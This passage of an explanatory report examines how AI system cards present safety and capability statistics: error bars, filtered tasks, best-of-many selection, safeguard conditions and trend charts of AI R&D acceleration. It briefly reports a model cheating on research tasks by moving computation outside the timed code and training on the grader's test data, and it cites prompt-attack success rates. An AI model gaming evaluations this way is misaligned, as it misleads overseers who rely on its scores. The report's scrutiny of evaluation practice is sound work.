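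In the same table, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 with thinking rose from 50.0 to 57.1 percent when Anthropic turned safeguards on. According to a footnote, this was because a single test case went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. Anthropic was right to say that the change was not statistically significant. However, across the four models in the table, each tested with and without thinking, the 200-attempt rate rose in five of the eight comparisons and fell in none. All eight comparisons use the same 14 test cases, so this is weak evidence that the safeguards do harm, but it is a good reason to ask whether they help much against a persistent attacker.

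### Best scores in bold

Miller notes that AI developers routinely bold the highest score without testing whether the lead is significant. In many tables of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic bolded the best score and underlined the second best, but warned that this formatting does not account for the margin of error. In a test of whether models refuse malicious coding requests, Mythos Preview scored highest, at 95.41 percent, and Opus 4.8 came second, at 95.08 percent. With 610 responses per model, the gap between them was two responses.

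The disclaimer is accurate, but a hurried reader sees only the bold type. A developer could instead bold every model that is statistically indistinguishable from the leader, or use no bold type in safety tables.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report shows how statistical models can separate the sources of variation in a test result and estimate the difficulty of each task. This could help a reviewer tell whether results vary because the AI system is unreliable or because some tasks are harder than others. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST was responding to tests that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify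 uncertainty properly.

### How trained readers misread error bars

Readers can misunderstand error bars. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) reports a study in which 473 authors of journal articles in psychology, neuroscience and medicine adjusted a figure until the difference between two averages looked just statistically significant. Many treated standard error bars and confidence intervals as much the same. Many also failed to see that it matters whether the two averages come from independent groups, which is the same issue as pairing in AI tests.

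Some charts don't define their error bars, which gives readers little chance of interpreting them correctly. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite editorial advice* cites an audit of a neurophysiology journal's 2015 papers, in which about 13 percent of the papers with error bars never defined them. The definition matters because error bars can show different things. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, in *Error bars in experimental biology*, distinguish bars that describe the spread of the data, such as the standard deviation, from bars that show how precise an estimate is. Collecting more data shrinks the bars that show precision but not, on average, the standard deviation.

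Even correctly labelled error bars may leave experts with the wrong impression. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the precision of the average, the spread of individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the precision tended to overestimate how much a treatment helped, while those who saw both judged it more accurately.

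The studies used treatments, not AI models, but readers can make the same mistake with averages from an AI judge. In the earlier example of a model that scored 10 in 26 of its 2,600 sessions and 1 in the rest, the average of 1.09 would have a 95 percent margin of error of only 0.03. A reader could take that small error bar to mean that the model almost never varies, when one session in a hundred got the worst possible score. Plotting the individual scores beside the average would prevent this.

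Good labels can prevent most of the other confusions. The checklist for authors included in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks them to state what kind of variation the bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Cumming and Finch (2005), in *Inference by Eye*, advise readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest, which in a comparison of two models is the difference between them. For a safety chart, the caption should therefore give:

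- the type of bar, the confidence level and the method, such as "95% Wilson interval";
- the unit counted, and what counts as a success;
- the number of independent tasks, and separately the number of attempts at each;
- whether the models faced the same tasks and, if they did, the paired difference with its own interval.

Two sentences could cover the first three items for the computer use test: "Share of 14 test cases in which at least one of 200 attacks succeeded. Bars show 95% Wilson intervals, treating each case as one observation." Anthropic would have to add the results for each case to cover the fourth.

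## Checking what was left out of the data

A developer can mislead readers by removing results before making a chart, even if every bar is correct, the axis is sensible and the error bars are proper. The chart won't show that anything was removed, so a reviewer has to look in the footnotes, the methods text, the blank cells of tables and the developer's previous reports.

### Where results drop out

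Results can disappear at six points between a test and its chart, and most of them leave some trace.

| What drops out | Trace it may leave in the report |
|---|---|
| Tasks | A task count below the benchmark's full size, or two different counts for the same test |
| Trials | A note about excluded runs, or a percentage that the stated number of trials cannot produce |
| Models | A blank cell, or a model that appears in one chart and is missing from the next |
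| Settings | Different scores for the same model in two reports, or results for only one effort level |
| Safeguard conditions | A label such as "safeguards on" or "helpful-only", with no result for the other condition |
| Whole evaluations | A test that appears in the previous report but not in the new one |

Task counts are the easiest thing to check. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes SWE-bench Multilingual as 300 problems but gives 297 in a chart caption, and doesn't explain the difference in either place. Leaving out three problems hardly matters in a set of 300, but it could in a hacking test with 20 tasks.

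Readers can also use percentages to spot missing trials. If every trial counts equally, the success rate must be a whole number divided by the number of trials. Twenty trials can give 60 or 65 percent but not 63, so a score of 63 would mean trials are missing or some count more than others. This check works only on small tests, because with hundreds of trials almost any rounded percentage is possible.

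A reviewer can find missing evaluations by comparing the tables of contents of two reports. The Mythos Preview card has headings for expert red teaming in biology and for two trials in which PhD biologists used the model. In the Opus 4.8 card, published seven weeks later, the only headings for biology results are for automated tests. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the difference, since it judged Opus 4.8 weaker overall than Mythos Preview. A reviewer should still look for the explanation, because automated tests can't measure how much a model helps a person.

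Test settings can change a score more than most filters do. Mythos Preview scored 82 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under the standard time limits. It scored 92.1 percent after Anthropic applied fixes from the next version of the test and raised the limit to four hours. Anthropic published both figures. If the same gap appeared in a test of dangerous ability, a developer that published only the lower score would make the model look ten points weaker.

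### When a filter is fair

Developers often have good reasons to drop data, because a broken task measures nothing. To create SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, experts reviewed 1,699 software repair problems and kept 500. Among the faults they were looking for were tests that rejected correct fixes. A filter is justified if it meets four conditions:

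1. The developer fixed the rule before seeing the results.
2. The rule does not depend on the model's score.
3. The report states how many items the filter removed.
4. The report shows the results with and without the filter.

A developer that chooses its filtering rule after seeing the results can try several rules and keep the most flattering one. A rule that depends on scores can favor a model even if nobody intends it to. If a report states how many data points were removed and shows the results with and without the filter, readers can judge how much the filter matters, even if they doubt the rule.

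The table applies these conditions to filters that Anthropic disclosed in two system cards and to one in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*.

| Filter | Fixed before results? | Independent of the model's score? | Number stated? | Shown with and without? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8: 34 of 200 ProgramBench tasks | Not stated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.8: 16 of 1,251 legal tasks with defective data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
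| GPT-5: 23 of 500 SWE-bench Verified problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview: research tasks that no longer separate models | No | No | No | No |
| Mythos Preview: research trials with validation exceptions | Not stated | No | No | No |
| Mythos Preview: coding problems that models may have memorized | No single cutoff | Partly | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI dropped the 23 problems because their solutions did not pass reliably on its systems. It had reported on a 477-problem subset since o3-mini, so it is unlikely to have chosen the problems to suit GPT-5.

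In ProgramBench, a model is given a compiled program and its documentation and must rebuild the program from scratch. Hidden tests then compare the copy with the original. Anthropic excluded 34 tasks on which the original program itself scored below 0.9, which it took as a sign of unreliable tests. This rule looks fair because it depends on the original program's score, not Claude's. But Yang, Lieret and colleagues (*ProgramBench*, 2026) had already discarded every test that the original program did not pass consistently, so something in Anthropic's setup may have differed from theirs. A reviewer should ask what differed, because the same problem could have affected the 166 tasks Anthropic kept.

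The Mythos Preview card covers a set of AI research tasks, such as speeding up a piece of software. Anthropic left out the tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they "do not discriminate between recent model generations", which a developer can know only after seeing the scores. Anthropic also seems to have applied the rule unevenly, since the remaining six rows include a pass rate and a suite on which Mythos Preview scored 0.65. The filter meets none of the four conditions, but it did little harm because Anthropic acknowledged that the model exceeded top human performance on these tasks and did not use the results in its threshold decision. It would be a serious fault if a developer cited the remaining hard tasks to show that its model still fell short of human researchers.

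In the same tests, Anthropic excluded every trial with a "validation exception" but did not say how many there were. Its checks looked for failed tools, faults in the test environment, refusals and cheating. Excluding refusals and failed tools raises the score, while excluding cheating lowers it. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. On one task, it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. On another, it found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting model on it.

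A developer measuring research ability is right to remove trials in which the model cheated. However, the rate of cheating is also a safety result, and readers can't calculate it unless the developer reports how many such trials there were. Anthropic's staff also checked every top-scoring trial by hand, which helps catch scores that are too high. In a test of dangerous ability, scores that are too low matter more, so the failed trials need at least as much checking.

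Anthropic's filter for memorized coding problems is the best example for other developers to follow. Anthropic used an AI auditor to estimate how likely it was that a model had copied each solution from its training data. It then plotted every model's score and the number of problems left at every possible cutoff, so readers don't have to trust the one Anthropic chose as its reference. At that cutoff, the filter removed 8 to 15 percent of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

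### Working out the bounds

If a report states how many tasks the developer dropped, a reader can calculate how far the missing results could move the score. If d is the share of tasks dropped and s is the score on the rest, both written as fractions:

lowest possible score = (1 − d) × s

highest possible score = (1 − d) × s + d

The range of possible scores on the full benchmark is always as wide as the share of tasks dropped. With its largest budget, Opus 4.8 scored 88 percent on the 166 ProgramBench tasks that Anthropic kept.

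1. A score of 88 percent on 166 tasks is worth 146.1 full marks.
2. If the model had scored zero on the other 34 tasks, its overall score would be 146.1 ÷ 200, or 73 percent.
3. If it had scored full marks on all 34, its overall score would be 180.1 ÷ 200, or 90 percent.

The upper figure is probably too high, because the original program scored below 90 percent on each dropped task. If a copy can't do better than the original, the highest possible score is about 88 percent.

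The calculation also assumes that every task counts equally. Anthropic reported a "hidden test pass rate", which could instead mean the share of all tests passed, pooled across tasks. The number of tests per task ranges from 224 to 14,645, so with pooling the largest task would count about 65 times as much as the smallest. If the dropped tasks contained half of all the tests, the possible range would then be 44 to 94 percent. Anthropic seems to have averaged by task, because it calculated the confidence intervals on two related charts from "score variance across the tasks", but a reviewer should still ask Anthropic to confirm this.

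The bounds could change some conclusions, but probably not the ranking of Opus 4.8 above Opus 4.7. With the same budget, Opus 4.7 scored 84 percent on the 166 tasks, so its score on all 200 would be between 70 and 87 percent. That range overlaps with the one for Opus 4.8, but both models would have faced the same 34 dropped tasks. To tie overall, Opus 4.7 would have had to beat Opus 4.8 by about 20 points on those tasks, after trailing it by 4 points on the others. This is unlikely because Anthropic dropped the tasks for a reason unrelated to either model.

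GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent on 477 problems, so its score on all 500 would be between 71.5 and 76.1 percent, depending on how many of the 23 missing problems it solved. The same calculation gives o3 between 65.9 and 70.5 percent, so GPT-5 would be ahead regardless of the missing results. But if a rival had scored 74 percent on all 500, which model scored higher could depend on the missing problems. Reported scores have commonly been based on different numbers of problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 489 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 484 for Epoch's own tests, while later Anthropic releases used all 500.

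For a dangerous ability, the upper bound matters most. Suppose a developer treats 85 percent on a hacking test as a warning sign and reports 83 percent after dropping 17 percent of the tasks. The full score could be anywhere from 69 to 86 percent, so the developer can't rule out that the model reached the warning level. If it had reported 80 percent, the upper bound would be 83 percent, which is below the warning level.

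Bounds don't help when the developer leaves out a whole measure. Yang, Lieret and colleagues count a ProgramBench task as solved only if the rebuilt program passes every test. None of the nine models they tested solved a task, and the best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on only 3 percent of tasks. They consider the average pass rate meaningful only for comparing models, because one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. In the ProgramBench section of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reports a pass rate of 88 percent but not the share of tasks solved. A reader could take this to mean that the model rebuilt most of the programs, but the figure doesn't show that it fully rebuilt any.

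Anthropic reported two results for a benchmark of legal work in the same system card. Opus 4.8 met 89.01 percent of the grading criteria on average, but met all the criteria on only 9.62 percent of tasks.

### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer can also report selectively without dropping any tasks by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models based on users' votes for the better of two answers from anonymous models.

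*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test unreleased versions privately and publish a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

Every rating includes some luck, and the version with the highest rating is likely to have had better luck than most. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest of their ratings will therefore be higher, on average, than the rating from testing just one. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but describe its size inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

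In a test on the real leaderboard, two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread that produced the simulated gain. In its own simulation, testing 50 versions produced a gain of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank as new votes came in. LMArena added that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test private versions if there was capacity. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the study mixed luck with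 real differences in quality, and that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

LMArena is right that chance could explain the gap between the identical copies, but a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting chance. The intervals for those copies imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would on average score about 21 points too high. That is well below 100 points, and on a live leaderboard the error shrinks as people keep voting. A test in a system card is usually run only once, so no later results correct the error.

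The software developer Simon Willison thought that LMArena had missed the study's most interesting point. He argued that letting developers leave their other scores unpublished encourages them to game the leaderboard and deprives the public of useful information about how well those developers are doing. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized. They disclosed this and explained that their own experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

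Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until the model collected 2,000 fresh votes.

On a test of dangerous ability, a lower score makes a model look safer. Suppose a developer tests 10 equally capable snapshots of a model, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the developer charts only the lowest score, it will be about 8 points too low on average. For each test, a safety report should therefore state how many versions the developer tested and the range of their scores.

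### Uneven comparisons and missing competitors

Readers can also mistake extra effort for extra ability. A table in the magazine R&D World (2026) gives results for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 percent as a single agent and 88.5 percent when several agents worked together. GPT-5.5 has only one score, 84.4 percent. If that score also came from a single agent, the two models are nearly tied, but comparing it with the higher Opus score would make Opus 4.8 look about four points better. R&D World labeled both Opus scores, so readers can make the right comparison, but a bar chart with one bar per model would have to leave out one of the Opus scores.

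The same problem arises when a developer compares one model's best attempt with another model's average. Anthropic avoided this for FrontierSWE, a set of long engineering projects, by ranking models both by their average over five attempts and by their best attempt. Its table of research-task results for Mythos Preview is harder to interpret because it mixes best scores with averages. The table also shows that the supporting software can make a large difference. On a code optimization task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard software and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version, exceeding Mythos Preview's 399-fold speedup.

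Missing competitor scores can make a narrow result look like a general one. Anthropic takes most competitors' scores from published sources, so a row in its tables is left partly empty if a competitor hasn't published a score. Its summary table for Mythos Preview has no competitor scores for SWE-bench Multilingual, so the bold type on Mythos Preview's score in that row means only that it beat Opus 4.6.

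Omitting a score can be better than publishing an unreliable one. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench with longer time limits, it reported a score for GPT-5.4 but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It explained in a footnote that it had struggled to reproduce Gemini's earlier results, including those from its own tests. Publishing the lower score would have been unfair to Google.

Which models a chart should include depends on the safety claim. If a developer argues that its model adds little danger because similar models are already available, the chart should include the most capable of them. Charts of capability over time often leave out every model that did not set a record, which can affect the slope.

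### Results with and without safeguards

Safeguards can hide a dangerous ability that someone could still use by getting around them, stealing the model or retraining it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2025) therefore argues that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. It found that most companies published only one of the two. Anthropic reported results before safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google reported results after safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

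They illustrated the argument with four models. They estimated the models' ability with harmless-looking questions about weapons-relevant chemistry, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
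| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Readers who saw only the accuracy column would think o1 and GPT-4o equally dangerous. If they saw only compliance, they would put o1 level with Claude and Gemini, although o1 knew considerably more and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the accuracy scores are only a rough guide. They chose their risk cutoffs, 60 percent accuracy and 20 percent compliance, only for illustration, but readers would need both measurements whatever the cutoffs.

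In June 2026, Anthropic made it easier to compare results with and without safeguards by releasing one model in two versions, Fable 5 with extra safeguards and Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, according to R&D World. On an ordinary benchmark like this one, the gap shows how much performance users lose because of the safeguards.

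Safeguards can also cause a result to be missing. Digital Applied's (2026) guide to the system card explains that Anthropic reported no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because rebuilding a compiled program triggers its cybersecurity safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers ran the model, it refused some prompts and passed others to the less capable Opus 4.8, with a fallback rate of 100 percent on ProgramBench. A chart that labeled that result as Fable 5's would have shown Opus 4.8's performance. A chart of results with safeguards on should state how many answers came from the backup model and how many requests the main model refused.

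### When researchers could see the missing trials

Outsiders usually cannot measure how much selective reporting distorts a body of evidence, because they don't have the missing results. Antidepressants are an exception. Drug companies have to report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to win approval for a drug, and they submit the trial plans in advance. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published.

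*Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA judged about half of the antidepressant trials positive, and that journals published all but one of those. Only 11 percent of the other trials were published with results that agreed with the FDA's verdict. The average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records, so selective reporting made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were.

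*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own, but 23 of those 32 appeared in papers that combined several trials. These papers rarely gave each trial's result on its original question. A composite score in a safety report can hide a bad result in the same way if it averages one alarming test with several reassuring ones.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, using a small sample of 30 trials. Journals had accurately reported 47 percent of the negative trials, and the exaggeration had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. The researchers think new rules on registering trials and publishing results played a major role in the improvement, although growing public attention may also have helped.

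Both studies measured exaggerated benefits, whereas a safety report is more likely to understate a danger. Turner and colleagues note that the older trials also reported serious side effects incompletely, which is a closer parallel. AI developers have no equivalent of the FDA's archive, so nobody can say whether selective reporting makes models look safer, or by how much.

### What outsiders cannot detect

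A careful reader can find a filter that the developer mentions, a blank cell or a test that disappears between reports. If the developer never mentions a test, there may be nothing to find. A reader with only the published report can't tell whether the developer:

- ran an evaluation and shelved it because of the result;
- tried several filters before choosing one;
- repeated a test until the score looked better;
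- stopped improving its instructions to the model once the score was conveniently low.

Outside reviewers who see unpublished material can catch some of this, though only in the records that the developer gives them.

A developer could make most omissions visible by publishing a short table with each chart that informs a decision. The table would give the number of tasks in the full benchmark, the number excluded and why, and the number shown on the chart. It would do the same for trials and list the versions and settings tested. Publishing each task's result would let outsiders apply their own filters, though for weapons tests a developer may have to withhold the tasks themselves. For sensitive cases, Bowen and colleagues propose that developers at least disclose whether the model exceeded a dangerous capability threshold fixed in advance.

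Developers should also list any evaluations that they ran or would normally report but left out. The Mythos Preview system card does this for MMMU-Pro, a test that uses images from sources such as textbooks and exams. Anthropic explained that it omitted the result because it had found a large fraction of the images in the model's training data and could not estimate how much they had raised the score.

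These disclosures still depend on the developer's honesty about what it ran. The FDA can spot a missing trial because it received the plan before the trial began. An AI developer could give an outside body a dated list of its planned tests, filters and numbers of attempts before testing begins. The developer could still change the plan, but the outside body could see each change and ask for the reason.

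## Checking trend lines used to judge capability thresholds

Some capability thresholds concern how fast models are improving, which a single score can't show. Under Anthropic's policy in April 2026, a model reached the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI was dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a trend chart to look for such a doubling. The company treated the chart as a way to rule out acceleration. If models aren't improving faster than before, AI is probably not speeding up the research, but if they are, someone still has to find out why.

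### How Anthropic builds its capability index

A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because models soon score close to 100 percent on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that each model has a single capability, C, and each benchmark a single difficulty, D, and that the two determine the score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

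A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise from there. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index based on this method. Anthropic adapted it in six steps:

1. Collect scores for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.
2. Find the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores at once. Each model now has one index value.
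3. For each Anthropic model, keep only the thinking and effort setting with the highest value.
4. Drop every model that did not beat all earlier ones.
5. Choose a breakpoint, then fit one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it.
6. Divide the later slope by the earlier one. The result is the slope ratio, and 2 means that the pace has doubled.

The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set theirs using one easy benchmark. A different choice would change every value on the index but not the ratio of the slopes, because the units cancel. The ratio is therefore safer to quote than a gain in points.

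The formula is much less precise for models that score near the top of a benchmark. Going from 98 to 99 percent raises a model's estimated capability about 18 times as much as going from 50 to 51 percent, so a few wrongly graded answers can greatly change a strong model's estimate. Anthropic acknowledged that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's index value especially uncertain.

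### Breakpoints and slope ratios

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. The slopes before the breakpoint are almost the same, so nearly all the difference comes from the slopes after it. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the steeper line is based on very little data.

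The vertical gap on the chart is easier to judge when converted into time. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, puts Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, fitted to eight models up to Opus 4.6. At that rate, the gap equals about five months of progress.

gap in time = 5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about 5.1 months

Mythos Preview was therefore about five months ahead of the trend line. The same gap would equal 4.4 months at the earlier card's slope of 15.7 points a year.

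A lead of five months doesn't correspond to any particular slope ratio. If the model at the breakpoint was exactly on the old trend and the second line runs straight from there to the newest model, then:

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of trend ÷ months since the breakpoint)

| Months since the breakpoint | Slope ratio for a lead of 5.1 months |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.4 |

The ratio exceeds 2 whenever the time since the breakpoint is shorter than the lead, so it also depends on the release date. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the lead would have been about four months and the window three, and the ratio would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.4.

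Ho and colleagues let their software choose the breakpoint, which removes one opportunity to pick a convenient date. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when they generated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommended using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

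Two straight lines joined at a breakpoint are also only one way to describe the data. Epoch AI compared seven shapes in its own study of acceleration, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several smooth curves. Its two-line version adds a breakpoint only if the fit improves enough to justify the extra complexity.

### Which models and benchmarks count

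Anthropic's rule of keeping only record-breaking models filters the data by score, so the results should be shown with and without it. Opus 4.7, Anthropic's next model after Mythos Preview, scored below it and so had no effect on the slope ratio. Anthropic placed Opus 4.7 just 1.0 point above the old trend, or less than a month ahead, but a reader who saw only the frontier line wouldn't know it had landed so close.

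There may be a good reason to leave out Opus 4.7. If Mythos Preview was a larger and more expensive kind of model than the Opus series, Opus 4.7 doesn't show the best the company could do. But in that case the jump might partly reflect a one-time increase in size, which a steeper line would wrongly show as a faster ongoing trend.

The mix of benchmarks also affects the result. Anthropic called this its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks its staff regularly track, and noted that this is itself a form of selection. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on a software repair test and worse on a test involving images, so an index with more coding tests would favor Claude models. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its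 weight without adding information.

A model's place on the index depends on how many evaluations are used to place it. Anthropic placed Opus 4.8 using 11 evaluations instead of 25. If all the evaluations were equally informative, using only 11 would make the model's error bars about 50 percent wider.

Anthropic calculated the error bars on the Mythos Preview chart by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. These refits share most of their data, so they differ less than refits on fresh sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the standard correction doubles the width of the bars. Anthropic doesn't mention a correction, so its error bars may be about half as wide as they should be. They also don't include the uncertainty from the choice of breakpoint, which has a large effect on the slope.

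Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the slope ratio changed. It called the ratio relatively stable in the method section but wrote in the conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Without a table of the recalculated ratios, readers can't tell which description is more accurate. In another check, Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend, but it didn't report the result.

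### Why Anthropic decided that AI was not the cause

The chart could not rule out acceleration, so the decision depended on the explanation for it. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was that the gains it could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them much. It couldn't publish the details because they were commercially sensitive, but it gave some to outside reviewers.

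Anthropic also pointed out that the chart covers past development, so any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models. The chart therefore isn't evidence that Mythos Preview would contribute little to building its successors.

The third reason concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that the pace of overall progress had still less than doubled, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

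That estimate depends heavily on how much researchers' output matters compared with computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, used a simple economic model in which the two matter about equally. Cotra calculated that speeding up researchers four- to ninefold would initially double the pace of progress. If progress follows a power law, a fourfold gain in productivity would speed it up by a factor of 1.3 on Anthropic's estimate and 1.5 to 2 on Cotra's.

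The survey is weak evidence for either estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said it was unclear what the 4x figure meant, how much Anthropic believed it, or how seriously the company had run the survey. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic described the survey as an informal, opt-in poll on Slack with 130 responses. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report criticized a different staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

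Finally, Anthropic followed up on each early claim that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic admitted that checking only the positive claims introduced some bias, since nobody was looking for contributions that staff had overlooked.

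Anthropic said the biggest factor in its decision, ahead of all these reasons, was its own daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. The slope ratio therefore mattered less to the decision than its place in the card might suggest, and a reviewer who corrected every flaw in the chart would still have to judge evidence that Anthropic had not published.

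### METR's assessment in November 2026

Seven months later, METR made its own estimate with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

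| Estimate from Anthropic's index | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The range across methods is wider than the confidence interval, and its lower end is close to no acceleration. A chart with only the main estimate and its interval would not have shown this. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, that Anthropic's earlier results were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

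In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased internal models ruled this out. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart without trend lines, with public models only, and with only the Opus series. According to dprkay, the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. On that reading, progress did speed up, but by less than a factor of two. The redrawn charts also showed that two of the internal models shared release dates with public ones and differed from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. These internal models may be versions of the public ones, in which case they add less evidence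 than separate models would.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

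The redactions make it hard to test other explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that was still active after METR's report, a pseudonymous blogger asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but showed a similar change in late 2025.

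The analysis by Ho and colleagues gives this some support. They found an industry-wide break in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95, and few people would attribute that break to the AI coding tools of the time. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It disagrees with the blogger about why fast progress has continued since, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can check that the trend bent upward but can't check the cause.

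### Just under two

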